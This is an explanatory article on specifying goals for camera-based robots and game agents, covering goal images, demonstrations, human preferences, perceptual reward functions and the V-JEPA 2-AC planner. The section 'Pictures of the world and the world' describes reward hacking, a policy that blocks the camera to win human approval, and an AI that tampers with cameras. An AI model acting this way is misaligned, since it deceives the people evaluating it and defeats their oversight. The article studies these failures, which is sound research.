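# Specifying goals for vision-based agents from images and human feedback

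## What it takes to give a seeing agent a goal

Goal specification is the problem of telling a machine what outcome it should bring about. Some agents, such as robot arms and programs that play video games, perceive the world through cameras or a screen. People can usually recognise the outcome they want from such an agent when they see it, but they cannot write it down as a formula over the images the agent receives. Instead, they photograph the finished task, record someone doing it, or judge the agent's own attempts, and a learning algorithm turns this material into a goal the agent can pursue.

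In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm faces a cabinet with three drawers and is given the instruction "open the middle drawer". The physics simulator records the distance *d* that the middle drawer has slid out, so one line is enough to state the goal. The arm succeeds if *d* ends at 54 millimetres or more. The completed fraction is *d*/54, limited to the range 0 to 1, so a drawer that is 27 millimetres open is half done.

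With a real cabinet, the robot isn't given *d*, only pictures. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used colour pictures of 84 by 84 pixels on a real arm, and even a picture that small is a list of 21,168 numbers. Which of them change when the drawer slides out depends on the camera's position, the light, the colour of the wood and whether the arm is in the way. Opening the upper drawer changes a similar patch of pixels a few rows higher. A formula that handles all this has to find the cabinet, tell the drawers apart and estimate depth, which means the programmer must build a vision system for a single task. Singh and colleagues point out that learning directly from pixels was supposed to make that work unnecessary. The usual solution is to add sensors. Earlier projects put accelerometers on doors and pointed thermal cameras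 at liquids to get a number that a formula could use. For some tasks it is not even clear which number to measure. *Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, 2016) gives the example of a robot that folds origami, for which the programmer would have to define correctness afresh for every figure.

### The basic terms

An *observation* is what the agent receives at one moment. On the drawer task, it consists of images from two cameras and readings of the arm's own state. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, written π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. A *rollout* is one recorded attempt. In the simulated drawer task, a rollout lasts 300 control steps. The policy receives a new observation 75 times and outputs the next four movements each time.

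A *reward* is a number that scores what happens at a step, and the sum of the rewards over a rollout is its return. The drawer robot could receive a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It could also receive a reward at every step for the increase in the completed fraction, which would distinguish a near miss from an arm that never moved. *Reinforcement learning* uses rewards to train a policy by trial and error. The policy produces rollouts, the reward scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average return.

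Rewards often arrive late, so most systems also learn a *value function*, V(o), which estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation. In an invented example with a reward of 1 for success, a gripper closed around the middle handle might have a value of 0.8 and a gripper closed around the upper handle a value of 0.1. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, use these values to compute the *advantage* of an action as the rewards collected over the next few steps, plus the value of the situation the agent then reaches, minus the value of the situation it started from. Moving from the upper handle to the middle one therefore has an advantage of about 0.7, although no reward has yet arrived.

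A *demonstration* is a recording of a person or another agent doing the task. If it includes the actions, for instance because the person steered a robot arm by remote control, *behaviour cloning* can use it directly, without a reward. The algorithm adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the actions the demonstrator took when given the same observations.

### Ways to convey the goal

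Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret almost anything a person does to inform a robot as a choice c from a set of options. A *grounding function*, ψ, maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The model gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where r is the reward the person has in mind and β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. Applying Bayes' rule then turns an observed choice into evidence about r. The model is an idealisation, since nobody chooses quite that regularly, but it draws attention to the right details, namely what else the person could have chosen and which behaviour the choice stands for.

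A single goal image is easy to make. Someone opens the middle drawer by hand and photographs the cabinet from the robot's viewpoint. But the photograph also records the lighting, the position of the arm and whatever was on top of the cabinet, and nothing in it marks the drawer as the part that matters. In their July 2026 survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that visual goals are sensitive to changes in viewpoint, robot body, object appearance and layout. One image also cannot express a goal that can be met in several ways. Singh and colleagues had a robot put a book into any empty slot on a shelf; with a goal image, the robot would have had to aim for the same slot every time, wherever its arm started.

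A set of success photographs can cover the alternatives, and what the photographs have in common suggests what matters. For the bookshelf, the researchers supplied 80 photographs, then answered 75 yes-or-no questions about situations the robot had reached during about three hours of practice. But a set of success photographs contains no failures. A classifier that has seen only a few kinds of failure may accept a picture of something else entirely, and a policy has many chances to produce such a picture during training.

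Demonstrations carry more information, since they show the procedure as well as the result. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice of one trajectory from all the possible ones, so the robot has to guess what else the demonstrator could have done, and it may guess wrong. The arm may have approached from the left because that is safer, or because the remote control made the right side awkward. Demonstrations are also hard to give, because the person has to steer the robot or move its arm by hand, which Singh and colleagues describe as unintuitive for most people. Ordinary video of a person opening a drawer is much easier to get but contains no robot actions. Edwards (2019) learned both value functions and policies from sequences of images alone in *Emulation and imitation via perceptual goal specifications*. Some behaviour can't be demonstrated by anyone, such as that of a robot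 with many joints and a shape very unlike a human's.

People can still compare examples of such behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Each answer provides little information. For example, if both clips end with the middle drawer open but the arm scrapes the cabinet in one of them, the preference is evidence about scraping but not about drawers. Singh and colleagues also object that early in training all the clips may be equally bad, which makes comparing them harder than answering yes or no.

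Ratings and success labels judge each attempt on its own. Amin and colleagues label each attempt by its outcome. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, add a quality score from 1 to 5 for the whole episode and have people mark the segments where the robot made a mistake. Labeling a whole attempt takes only one decision, but the label does not show when things went right or wrong. Finding those moments requires a value function or more annotation.

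Finally, a goal can be given as a sentence. This is the easiest signal to provide, and according to Zhang and colleagues, most current models of task progress take their goal in this form. A model pretrained to match images with text can then score how well the camera's view fits the sentence. But many different behaviours can satisfy the same sentence. "Open the middle drawer" covers a gentle pull, a yank that takes the drawer off its runners, and an attempt that also opens the upper drawer. Similarly, Ai and colleagues note that an instruction to open a fridge door does not specify how the gripper should grasp the handle.

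### Scoring behaviour, or telling the policy what to do

Any of these signals can enter training as a reward or as an input. When the signal is a reward, a learned *reward model* scores observations or rollouts, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the score. When it is an input, the policy π(a | o, g) receives the goal g along with the observation o and learns from recordings which actions go with which goal.

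Zhang and colleagues sort the wide range of current reward methods into four families. The first uses a pretrained model without further training, and the reward is either the similarity between image and sentence or the probability the model gives to "true" after a prompt about whether the task is complete. The second learns from order, either by assuming that later frames of a successful recording are closer to the goal than earlier ones or by collecting rankings of clips. The third, newer family fine-tunes *vision-language models*, which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture, to judge progress or success when prompted. The fourth has a language model write the reward as a program, which brings back the original difficulty because the program needs a *d* as input.

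The same survey warns that progress is a hidden state of the task that depends on what has happened before, so it can't be read from a single frame. If the instruction is to open the middle drawer and close it again, the same picture of a shut cabinet should get a *progress score* of 0 at the start and 1 at the end. A model that receives one image at a time cannot give both scores, and a model that receives a short window of images has the same problem when the relevant event falls outside the window.

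When a policy takes its goal as an input, it can learn from recordings that have no score, because the last frame of each recording shows a goal that the recorded actions reached. Ai and colleagues use such frames to train an image generator. Given the current view and a short instruction, it learns to produce the frame at the end of the matching segment. When the robot runs, the generator supplies a *subgoal image*, a picture of the state to reach next, so nobody has to photograph the goal. Their policy also takes the quality ratings and mistake labels as inputs. During training, these describe how well each recorded episode went, so the policy can learn even from failed episodes. At run time, the operator sets these inputs to the highest quality and no mistakes.

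Giving a policy the goal as input and training it with a reward can go wrong in different ways. A policy that takes the goal as input learns from recorded behaviour, so a goal unlike any in the recordings may produce poor or irrelevant movements. Training with a reward can produce behaviour that nobody has recorded, but it searches for high scores, so it can also find behaviour that scores well only because of an error in the scoring.

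### Why systems copy and score at the same time

Copying demonstrations gives a policy a competent start. An arm that begins with random movements may rarely touch the cabinet and never open the middle drawer, in which case it learns nothing from a reward given only for success. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) describes an early system built to test learned visual rewards. Even that system needed demonstrations to initialise its simple policy before it could learn complex manipulation efficiently.

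Cloning, however, treats every recorded action as correct. If the demonstrator bumped the upper drawer on the way, the policy learns to bump it. Errors also compound. A gripper two centimetres off target produces an image that no demonstrator produced, so the next action is partly a guess, and the image after that is even less like the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues add that a policy trained purely by imitation can be no better than its demonstrations. Ai and colleagues describe a further problem with large mixed collections as averaging. When some people approach the handle from above and others from below, naive training can yield an approach that does neither well.

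A reward can favour an opening that is faster or surer than any on record, but the policy can also learn to exploit the reward's errors. Singh and colleagues explain how this happens with success classifiers. The policy reaches images unlike those the classifier was trained on, the classifier wrongly gives some of them a high probability of success, and training steers the policy back to those images. Raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*. A common way to limit it is to subtract from the reward a penalty for straying from a *reference policy*, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning began, which keeps the search close to the imitated behaviour.

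*Selective imitation* combines the two by applying the judgment to the recordings. Suppose a demonstrator catches the upper drawer, pushes it shut, and then opens the middle one cleanly. Plain cloning copies all of it, while selective imitation copies only the last part, or gives it more weight, because a value function or progress score indicates that the task advanced there. The resulting policy can be better than the average recording and can combine good moments from different people. It is also harder to exploit than free optimisation, because it copies only actions that a person or machine has carried out. It still depends on the judgment, and a progress score that counts any moving drawer as progress would select the wrong half of the demonstration. Amin and colleagues object that filtering and weighting discard or play down much of the data. They train on all of it, label each action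 by whether its advantage was high, and then run the robot with the label set to high advantage.

### Pictures of the world and the world

The grounding problem is that all of these signals concern images, while the person's wish concerns an actual drawer. More feedback does not solve it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the problem for comparisons. Let s be the true course of events and G(s) its worth to the person. The person sees only observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and prefers the clip with the higher expected worth under that belief. A reward model fitted to such preferences recovers G_obs(s), the worth the person would assign on seeing the images that s produces. Even with unlimited comparisons, reinforcement learning then maximises the average of G_obs rather than the average of G, which the person wanted.

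Suppose that in the drawer example an open middle drawer is worth 1 and a closed one 0, and that whenever the arm blocks the view, the person thinks the drawer is 80 percent likely to be open. One policy works in full view and succeeds in 70 percent of its attempts, so its true average and its G_obs average are both 0.7. Another always parks the arm in front of the cabinet and never opens anything. Its true average is 0 but its G_obs average is 0.8, so training on the person's judgments would favor it. The example relies on the person not knowing how the second policy behaves. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would make no such error on average, but they call that case unrealistic.

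The same worry appears in less formal writing about much larger stakes. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on human values, describes a hypothetical person who ranks possible worlds from snapshots and overlooks an atrocity they would care about a great deal, because the snapshots don't show it. Christiano (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considers an AI that plans toward futures that look good on camera, including ones where it has tampered with the cameras.

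Adding a viewpoint can help with hidden facts, and so can building a model of what the evaluator can see into the training. Lang and colleagues prove that the second approach sometimes identifies G up to a constant, but in other realistic cases leaves an ambiguity that no amount of feedback from the same viewpoint can resolve. Neither remedy helps when the fact is visible but the scoring ignores it. On the drawer task, the reward model that Luo and colleagues tested responded to a drawer opening but not to whether it was the drawer named in the instruction, although the camera showed which drawer opened. For such cases, they recommend training data that includes recordings of the right action on the wrong object.

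## Rewarding similarity to a picture: perceptual reward functions

The most direct way to get a reward from a photograph of the finished task is to measure how closely the agent's current view resembles it. Edwards and colleagues proposed an early general version of this idea in 2016 and called it a *perceptual reward function*. The programmer writes the function once and needs only a new picture for each new task. How well this works depends on how resemblance is measured, and much of the later research tried to find better measures.

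### Comparing pixels

The simplest measure is pixel distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding pixels in the two pictures. The reward is minus this distance, so the reward for a perfect match is 0.

Some invented numbers for the drawer task show how a change in lighting can distort this distance. The camera gives a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the goal photograph shows the middle drawer open. With the drawer shut, 120 pixels differ from the photograph by 0.5 each. The squared differences add up to 120 × 0.25 = 30, which makes a distance of about 5.5. If somebody then moves the lamp and a faint shadow darkens 3,000 pixels by 0.15 each, the squared differences add up to 3,000 × 0.0225 = 67.5 even when the drawer is open exactly as in the photograph. That is a distance of about 8.2, so the finished task scores worse than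 the shut drawer did under the original light.

A shadow that stays put during an attempt does less harm than this suggests, because it appears in images of good and bad outcomes alike. With the lamp moved, a shut drawer is at distance 9.9 and an open one at 8.2, so opening the drawer is still rewarded, although the gain has shrunk from 5.5 to 1.7.

The arm is a worse problem, because the policy controls it. Suppose the photograph shows the arm parked at the side. When the gripper reaches the handle, the arm hides 300 pixels of cabinet and exposes 300 pixels where the photograph shows the arm. Each of these 600 pixels differs from the photograph by 0.4, which adds 96 to the sum of squared differences. The distance starts at 5.5, rises to 11.2 when the gripper reaches the handle, drops to 9.8 when the drawer is open, and reaches 0 only after the arm returns to the side. The first moves the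 agent needs to make therefore lower its reward, and staying still gives the highest reward it has found until it happens on the whole sequence.

Small objects cause a different problem. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots the pixel distance during a successful run in a simulated task with a point mass and a wall. The point mass reached the goal position after four seconds. The distance fluctuated around the same level until the point mass was close to the goal, and even afterwards it never fell to zero because the images never matched exactly. The distance probably plateaued because, once a small object no longer overlaps its place in the goal picture, about as many pixels differ when it is ten pixels away as when it is sixty.

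The scale of the reward also has to be chosen carefully. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) includes a baseline with the reward exp(−‖s − g‖²/σ), where s is the current image and g the goal image, and the researchers tuned σ separately for each environment. The shut drawer would earn 0.37 with σ = 30 but only about 10⁻¹³ with σ = 1, which is practically the same as any other failure.

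Still, raw pixels are sometimes enough. In *Learning-Free Methods for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Images*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Van de Kleut (2021) trained policies that received only images of the environment and a goal image, and found that negative pixel distance was a strong baseline. Van de Kleut also tested distances between the outputs of a convolutional network with random, untrained weights, which beat distances between features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

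The drawer arithmetic suggests that such a result can be expected when the camera and the light stay fixed and the agent can reproduce everything in the goal picture, including its own pose. Whatever has to move should also be large enough in the image for partial progress to change the distance. Bringing an arm to a photographed pose in a simulator fits these conditions well, but opening a drawer in a kitchen with a window does not, partly because the daylight changes.

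### Comparing shapes and movement

The 2016 method first turns the agent's view and the goal picture into two comparable images, the agent template T_A and the goal template T_G, rather than comparing their pixels directly. It crops each template to the smallest upright rectangle around its non-black pixels, then rescales one to the size of the other, so that differences in position and size matter less.

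Next it computes a *histogram of oriented gradients* (HOG) for each template. A gradient is the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The method divides the image into cells, tallies the directions of the gradients in each cell, and joins the tallies into one long list. This list describes edges and shapes but leaves out colour and texture. The distance D(T_A, T_G) is the Euclidean distance between the two lists, and the reward is

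F(T_A, T_G) = 1/e^D.

Identical lists earn 1, a distance of 1 earns 0.37, and a distance of 3 earns 0.05.

Edwards and colleagues tested three kinds of template, each on its own task, against an ordinary reward that a programmer had written using the task's internal variables. In the game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, they compared the whole screen with a plain black picture made in a paint program, since a finished game has no bricks. The ordinary reward was 1 for each brick. After 60,000 episodes, the agent rewarded for matching the picture was close to the best possible score. The other agent had done well early on and then got worse, which the researchers attributed to a learning rate that probably needed tuning. The result is therefore weak evidence that the picture is better, which the researchers didn't claim. They wanted to show that behaviour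 learned from a picture could be at least as good.

In Flappy Bird, a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The goal was a small picture of the bird in a gap, which was made by dragging the bird there in a screenshot. The method slid this picture across the current screen and scored the patch that matched best. The ordinary reward was 1 for being between the pipes, 0.1 for each step and −1 for a crash. The agent trained with the picture again got the higher score.

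Both games are flawed tests because the reward F is always positive. An agent collects more of it simply by staying alive, which is much of what these games require. The researchers noticed this and played the games themselves. They found that the screens with the highest and lowest rewards made sense, but this check covers only the extremes. They compared F only with the hand-written reward. A comparison with a constant reward for every step would have shown how much the picture contributed. They also warned that an agent might never finish a task that has an end if it can keep collecting positive rewards.

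The third task was about movement. A *motion template* condenses a sequence of frames into a single image by marking the pixels that changed, with recent changes brighter than old ones. It contains no colour or texture, so a recording of a person can serve as the goal for a robot. A simulated face of the humanoid robot Kobian had 10 steps to look happy or surprised, using 13 actions that moved 24 points on its eyebrows and mouth. The ordinary reward measured how far those points were from their places on a target face.

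With motion templates recorded in the simulator, the agent converged to the correct expressions, as it did with the ordinary reward. With templates from videos of human faces, it converged for surprise but not quite for happiness. Both faces were recognisable, with a wide, slightly open mouth for happiness and raised eyebrows and a tall mouth for surprise. More convincingly, as the agents trained on the other two rewards improved, their movements also came closer to the human templates, which had played no part in their training.

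### Learning the similarity

HOG features can match a human mouth to a robot mouth because the two have roughly the same shape, but they don't help when the goal and the agent's view share no shapes. For such cases, *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Sood and Isbell, 2017) replaces the fixed measure with a learned one. One network turns the agent's view s into a list of numbers φ(s), and a second, with the same architecture but its own weights, turns the goal picture g into a list ψ(g) of the same length. The reward is the dot product of the two lists, R(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g).

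The training data are matched pairs, each with an image of a state that satisfies a goal and a picture that stands for that goal. At each step, training draws two pairs, (s₁, g₁) and (s₂, g₂), and minimises

max(0, R(s₂, g₁) − R(s₁, g₁) + 1) + max(0, R(s₁, g₂) − R(s₁, g₁) + 1).

The loss is zero once the matching pair scores at least 1 more than both mismatched pairs. If the match scores 5 and the mismatches score 4.5 and 2, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0, so training widens the gap between the 5 and the 4.5.

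In the first task, the agent had to find the green, blue or yellow room in a maze and stay there. The goal was either a photograph of a hand signing the first letter of the colour or a spectrogram (a picture of sound) of a voice saying "Go to the blue room". In the second, the agent played four bars on a synthesised piano with seven keys and two note lengths. It observed a spectrogram of what it had played, and the goal was either the sheet music or a spectrogram of the same song played on a guitar.

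The researchers first tested the rewards without any agent. They took 5,000 new pairs and checked how often a state got its highest reward from the correct goal picture.

| Goal picture | Correct matches | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Hand sign (maze) | 98.0% | 34.2% |
| Spoken command (maze) | 98.6% | 34.2% |
| Guitar recording (piano) | 90.4% | 0.2% |
| Sheet music (piano) | 88.8% | 0.2% |

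The speech figure is less impressive than it looks, since all the commands for a colour came from one recording with the pitch varied.

Then they trained agents in two mazes. The spoken command worked in both, but the hand sign worked in only one, despite its 98% accuracy. A map of the reward at every position in the maze suggested why. The hand-sign reward was also positive in some hallways, so an agent could stay there and collect reward at every step without discovering that the right room gave more. The training pairs had included only goal states, so nothing in the loss had set the reward for a hallway. The researchers proposed adding random states to the training data. They also noted that a reward equal to minus a distance doesn't encourage loitering, since it is never above zero. In the piano task, they avoided the problem by giving the reward only at the end of the song.

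This is an early, small example of a reward model that passes an accuracy test but fails to train a policy, because the agent spends much of its time in states unlike those in the test.

### From one picture to whole recordings

A recording also shows the intermediate steps of a task, which Sermanet, Xu and Levine rewarded in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, also from 2016. They used a smartphone to film about a dozen examples each of door opening and pouring, and passed every frame through Inception, a network that others had trained to classify photographs. They used its internal activations as features, without training the network further.

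An algorithm divided each video into a fixed number of steps by minimising how much the features varied within each step, so nobody had to define the steps by hand. A simple classifier then learned to recognise each step. The reward was a weighted sum of the classifiers' outputs that excluded the starting state and gave each later step twice the weight of the one before. On new door videos divided into two steps, the recognised steps overlapped with human labels by 75%, against 34% for random output. With three steps the overlap fell to 54%, and the signal for a hand on the handle was often noisy.

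That was accurate enough to train a real robot to open a door. The arm started with a movement, taught by hand, that opened the door about 10% of the time. The reward came from 11 videos, which in some versions showed only people using their own hands, or different doors. After up to 11 rounds of 10 attempts, the robot opened the door every time. It learned about as fast as, or faster than, an otherwise similar system that got its reward from a motion sensor in the door handle. However, the camera's viewpoint was fixed, and the researchers cropped the images to the door. In one pouring video, the reward stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because the liquid was too transparent.

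Edwards's 2019 dissertation similarly moves from single pictures to observed sequences with no recorded actions. One chapter is about learning values. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (Edwards and Isbell, 2019) assumes that a recording ends at the goal and takes no detours. The last frame then has value 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the first of five frames has a value of 0.66. A network trained on these values from 10 pouring videos predicted rising values for a new video as the glass filled. In CoinRun, a platform game where the player runs to a coin, agents that used values learned from 1,000 expert episodes learned much faster than agents trained with standard reinforcement learning.

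Another chapter describes a method that learns a policy directly, without a reward. In *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2018), a network predicts the next image for each of a small set of unnamed actions. Training corrects only the prediction closest to the actual next image, so each unnamed action comes to stand for one kind of change, such as a step to the right. The network also learns which kind of change the expert tends to produce in each situation. The agent then needs a little practice to learn which of its real controls produces each change.

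### Which features of the picture are the goal

A goal picture doesn't show which part of it matters, so Sermanet, Xu and Levine warned that a learner might give too much weight to the colour of a door under a certain light and too little to whether the door is open.

Any measure of similarity has to determine which differences from the goal image matter, and a fixed measure does this before anyone has chosen a task. HOG features leave out colour, so they could not have distinguished a blue room from a green one of the same shape. Cropping to the non-black part of an image discards the position of a lone object on a black background, so it fails if the task is to move that object to the left. The black Breakout goal contains no bricks, paddle or ball, and only someone who knows the game can tell that the missing bricks are what matters. The Flappy Bird goal was less ambiguous because a person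 had cut out the relevant part.

Several examples can help identify which features matter. For each step, one version of the door-opening reward scored the features and kept the best 32. A feature scored higher the more its average differed between that step and the rest of the recordings, and lower the more it varied within either group. A shadow that comes and goes at random would score badly. But if opening the door always lets in light from the corridor, brightness would score about as well as the position of the door, and a robot could get some of the reward from the light of a lamp while the door was still closed.

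Later work mostly used fixed measures as baselines and learned the similarity measure instead, often from the agent's own experience. In *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*, the learned similarity followed γ^h, where h is the number of steps left to the goal, while pixel distance was uninformative in the same run. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* trains one network on situation-action pairs and another on later situations, so that situations that actually followed a pair lie closer to it than random ones do. The paper proves that this similarity is a value function for a certain reward. Other systems measure distance in the feature space of a large pretrained model, or train a classifier on many success photographs.

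A time-based measure rewards the arm for reaching toward the handle, which pixel distance penalized. However, the goal is still the whole photograph, including the parked arm. *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks* (2025) replaces the full goal image with a mask that marks the target object. This removes the lamp and the rest of the cabinet from the goal, but a mask over the middle drawer does not show whether the drawer should end up open or shut.

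## Planning toward a goal photograph: V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot control system that Meta published in June 2025, also takes a whole photograph as its goal, including the arm and background. It compares pictures by learned features instead of a hand-built measure of similarity. Instead of using a policy, it predicts at each step how the scene would look after each of many possible movements, and the robot makes the movement whose predicted result is closest to the photograph. As with the perceptual reward functions of 2016, a new task needs only a new picture.

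### Learning what a movement does to the picture

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained the system in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video and no robot data. An encoder network turns video into features, which are lists of numbers describing small patches of the picture. During training, a second network predicts the features of hidden patches from those of the visible ones. Because it predicts features rather than pixels, the features can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

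In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on Droid, a public collection of recordings of people steering a Franka robot arm by remote control. The predictor receives the features of the current frame, the state of the arm and an action, and outputs the features of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. The arm's state consists of seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper), and the action is the change in these numbers between the two frames. The first term of the training loss is the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and actual features. The second term applies the same measure after two steps, with the predictor's first output fed back in as input, because planning will use the predictor in that way.

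This stage used under 62 hours of video. The researchers call it unlabelled because they used no rewards, task names or success labels, and they kept failed attempts in the data. But the method still needs the recorded arm positions, so videos of people could not replace the robot recordings here.

### Choosing one movement

The encoder turns the current camera image into features z_k and the goal photograph into features z_g. With s_k for the state of the arm and â_1:T for a candidate sequence of T actions, the planner minimises what the paper calls an energy:

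ℰ(â_1:T; z_k, s_k, z_g) := ‖P(â_1:T; s_k, z_k) − z_g‖₁

P is the predictor, applied T times, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. Each image becomes a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers per cell, and the sum runs over all of these numbers. If the task concerns a cup that fills four cells, each of the other 252 cells counts as much as each of those four.

The planner searches for a good sequence with the cross-entropy method, which samples candidates, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats. In an example with invented numbers, the photograph shows the gripper around a cup, but the gripper is now 10 centimetres to the right of the cup. The current picture is at distance 0.60 from the photograph. The planner samples three sequences of two movements each.

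| Candidate | First movement | Second movement | Predicted distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 cm toward the cup | 5 cm toward the cup | 0.20 |
| B | 5 cm up | 5 cm toward the cup | 0.45 |
| C | 5 cm away from the cup | 5 cm toward the cup | 0.60 |

It keeps A and B and averages them, which gives a first movement of 2.5 centimetres toward the cup and 2.5 centimetres up, and a second of 5 centimetres toward the cup. The next round draws new candidates around these averages. Candidates that rise less score better, so the upward part shrinks each round. After the last round, the robot makes only the first movement of the averaged sequence. Then the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again.

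Because the robot plans again after every movement, it can tolerate prediction errors. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres along one axis, but the energy was lowest at about 5 centimetres in the same direction. A robot that undershoots like this still reaches the goal after a few more steps. On three tasks that only required moving the gripper to a photographed position, the arm got closer with every step and ended within 4 centimetres of the goal.

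*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had already used this way of planning. It trained a predictor on top of DINOv2, a frozen image encoder, and searched for actions that minimised the squared distance between the predicted features and those of a goal image. In PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the planner succeeded in 90% of trials. DreamerV3, which learns its own features, succeeded in 30% with the same planning method. The planner needed separate features for each image patch, and its success rate fell to 44% when a single list of numbers represented the whole image. All six environments were simulated, and the predictor had to be trained on recordings from each one. V-JEPA 2-AC applied the method to real robot arms in rooms that did not appear in its training data.

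### Results in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the system with a single uncalibrated camera on Franka arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in Droid. Their main baseline was Octo, a policy that takes a goal image as input. They took a version that others had trained on more than a million robot recordings and trained it further on all of Droid by behaviour cloning, using later frames of each recording as goals. Each percentage comes from 10 trials.

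| Task | Octo, lab 1 | Octo, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 20% | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 20% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 20% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Pick and place a box | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |

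V-JEPA 2-AC does much better than Octo on tasks where the gripper has to close on something in the right place, and it does so in both laboratories. The individual percentages are less reliable. Picking up and placing the box succeeded more often than grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp, so the two tests probably differed in more than length. The results also depended heavily on the camera's position. When the robot's base is out of view, a single image does not determine which way is "forward" for the arm, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked in all the experiments.

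The researchers also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator that they trained on Droid to respond to actions. Both planned with the cross-entropy method on one graphics card in the second laboratory. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose one action, using 10 rounds of 80 candidates each. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even with 800 candidates per round. Cosmos reached positions in 80% of trials. It grasped the box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2-AC, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 steps, so planning one takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos.

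### Three photographs for one task

In these experiments the planner planned only one movement ahead. This works for reaching, because every step toward the goal position also makes the camera image more like the photograph, but it does not work for pick-and-place. Suppose the photograph shows the cup on a plate with the gripper beside it, and the cup is now on the other side of the table. Moving the empty gripper to the plate immediately makes the arm match the photograph. Fetching the cup makes the match worse at first and improves it only many steps later.

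The researchers therefore supplied three goal images, showing the object first in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The planner planned toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. It switched images based only on the step count, so a robot that had missed the cup would still move toward the plate after the fourth step. The system found the movements between the photographs, but a person had divided the task into grasping, carrying and placing. In later systems, a generator produces such subgoal images.

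Assran and colleagues give two reasons why searching further ahead is hard. Prediction errors accumulate as the predictor's outputs become its inputs, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

### Why a similar picture can be many steps away

When the goal is beyond a planner's horizon, the planner should pick the reachable state that leaves the fewest actions to the goal. The energy measures how much a state's features differ from those of the goal photograph, not how many actions remain. In a maze, for example, two positions on either side of a wall look almost the same, but the path between them may be long.

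*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested whether poor prediction causes this problem. On 16 simulated manipulation tasks, the planner used the simulator itself as its predictor, so every prediction was correct. The true distance of the hand and the objects from their target positions replaced feature distance. The planner looked five steps ahead and succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps away. A learned predictor on top of V-JEPA 2.1, a newer encoder, reached 40% at twenty steps, so a better predictor would have gained almost nothing at that distance.

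Necessary detours are one cause. The other is that when the target is far beyond the end of the prediction, good and bad candidates end at nearly the same distance from it. The second cause may be more common in these tasks, since the distance fell almost steadily along expert demonstrations but did not separate good candidates from bad ones.

The same researchers measured how far ahead a target could be while the score still ranked an expert's next actions above at least 90 of 100 random alternatives. With five-step predictions, the limit was five to ten steps for all five encoders tested, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Using a predictor 81 times larger did not extend the limit. They also ran the released V-JEPA 2-AC on recordings from a different robot. Its score favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step away and was close to chance at ten steps, though the unfamiliar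 robot may explain some of that decline.

For distant goals, the planner succeeded 30% of the time when it predicted five steps ahead and replanned, 47% when its predictions extended as far as the goal, and 76% when it received pictures from an expert demonstration as nearby subgoals. The three photographs in the V-JEPA 2-AC experiments served the same purpose.

### Features whose distance counts steps

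Another solution is to train the features so that the distance between them reflects the number of steps left to the goal. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani et al., 2022) describes an early attempt, value-implicit pre-training (VIP). VIP trains an encoder on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities, and treats the last frame of any clip as its goal.

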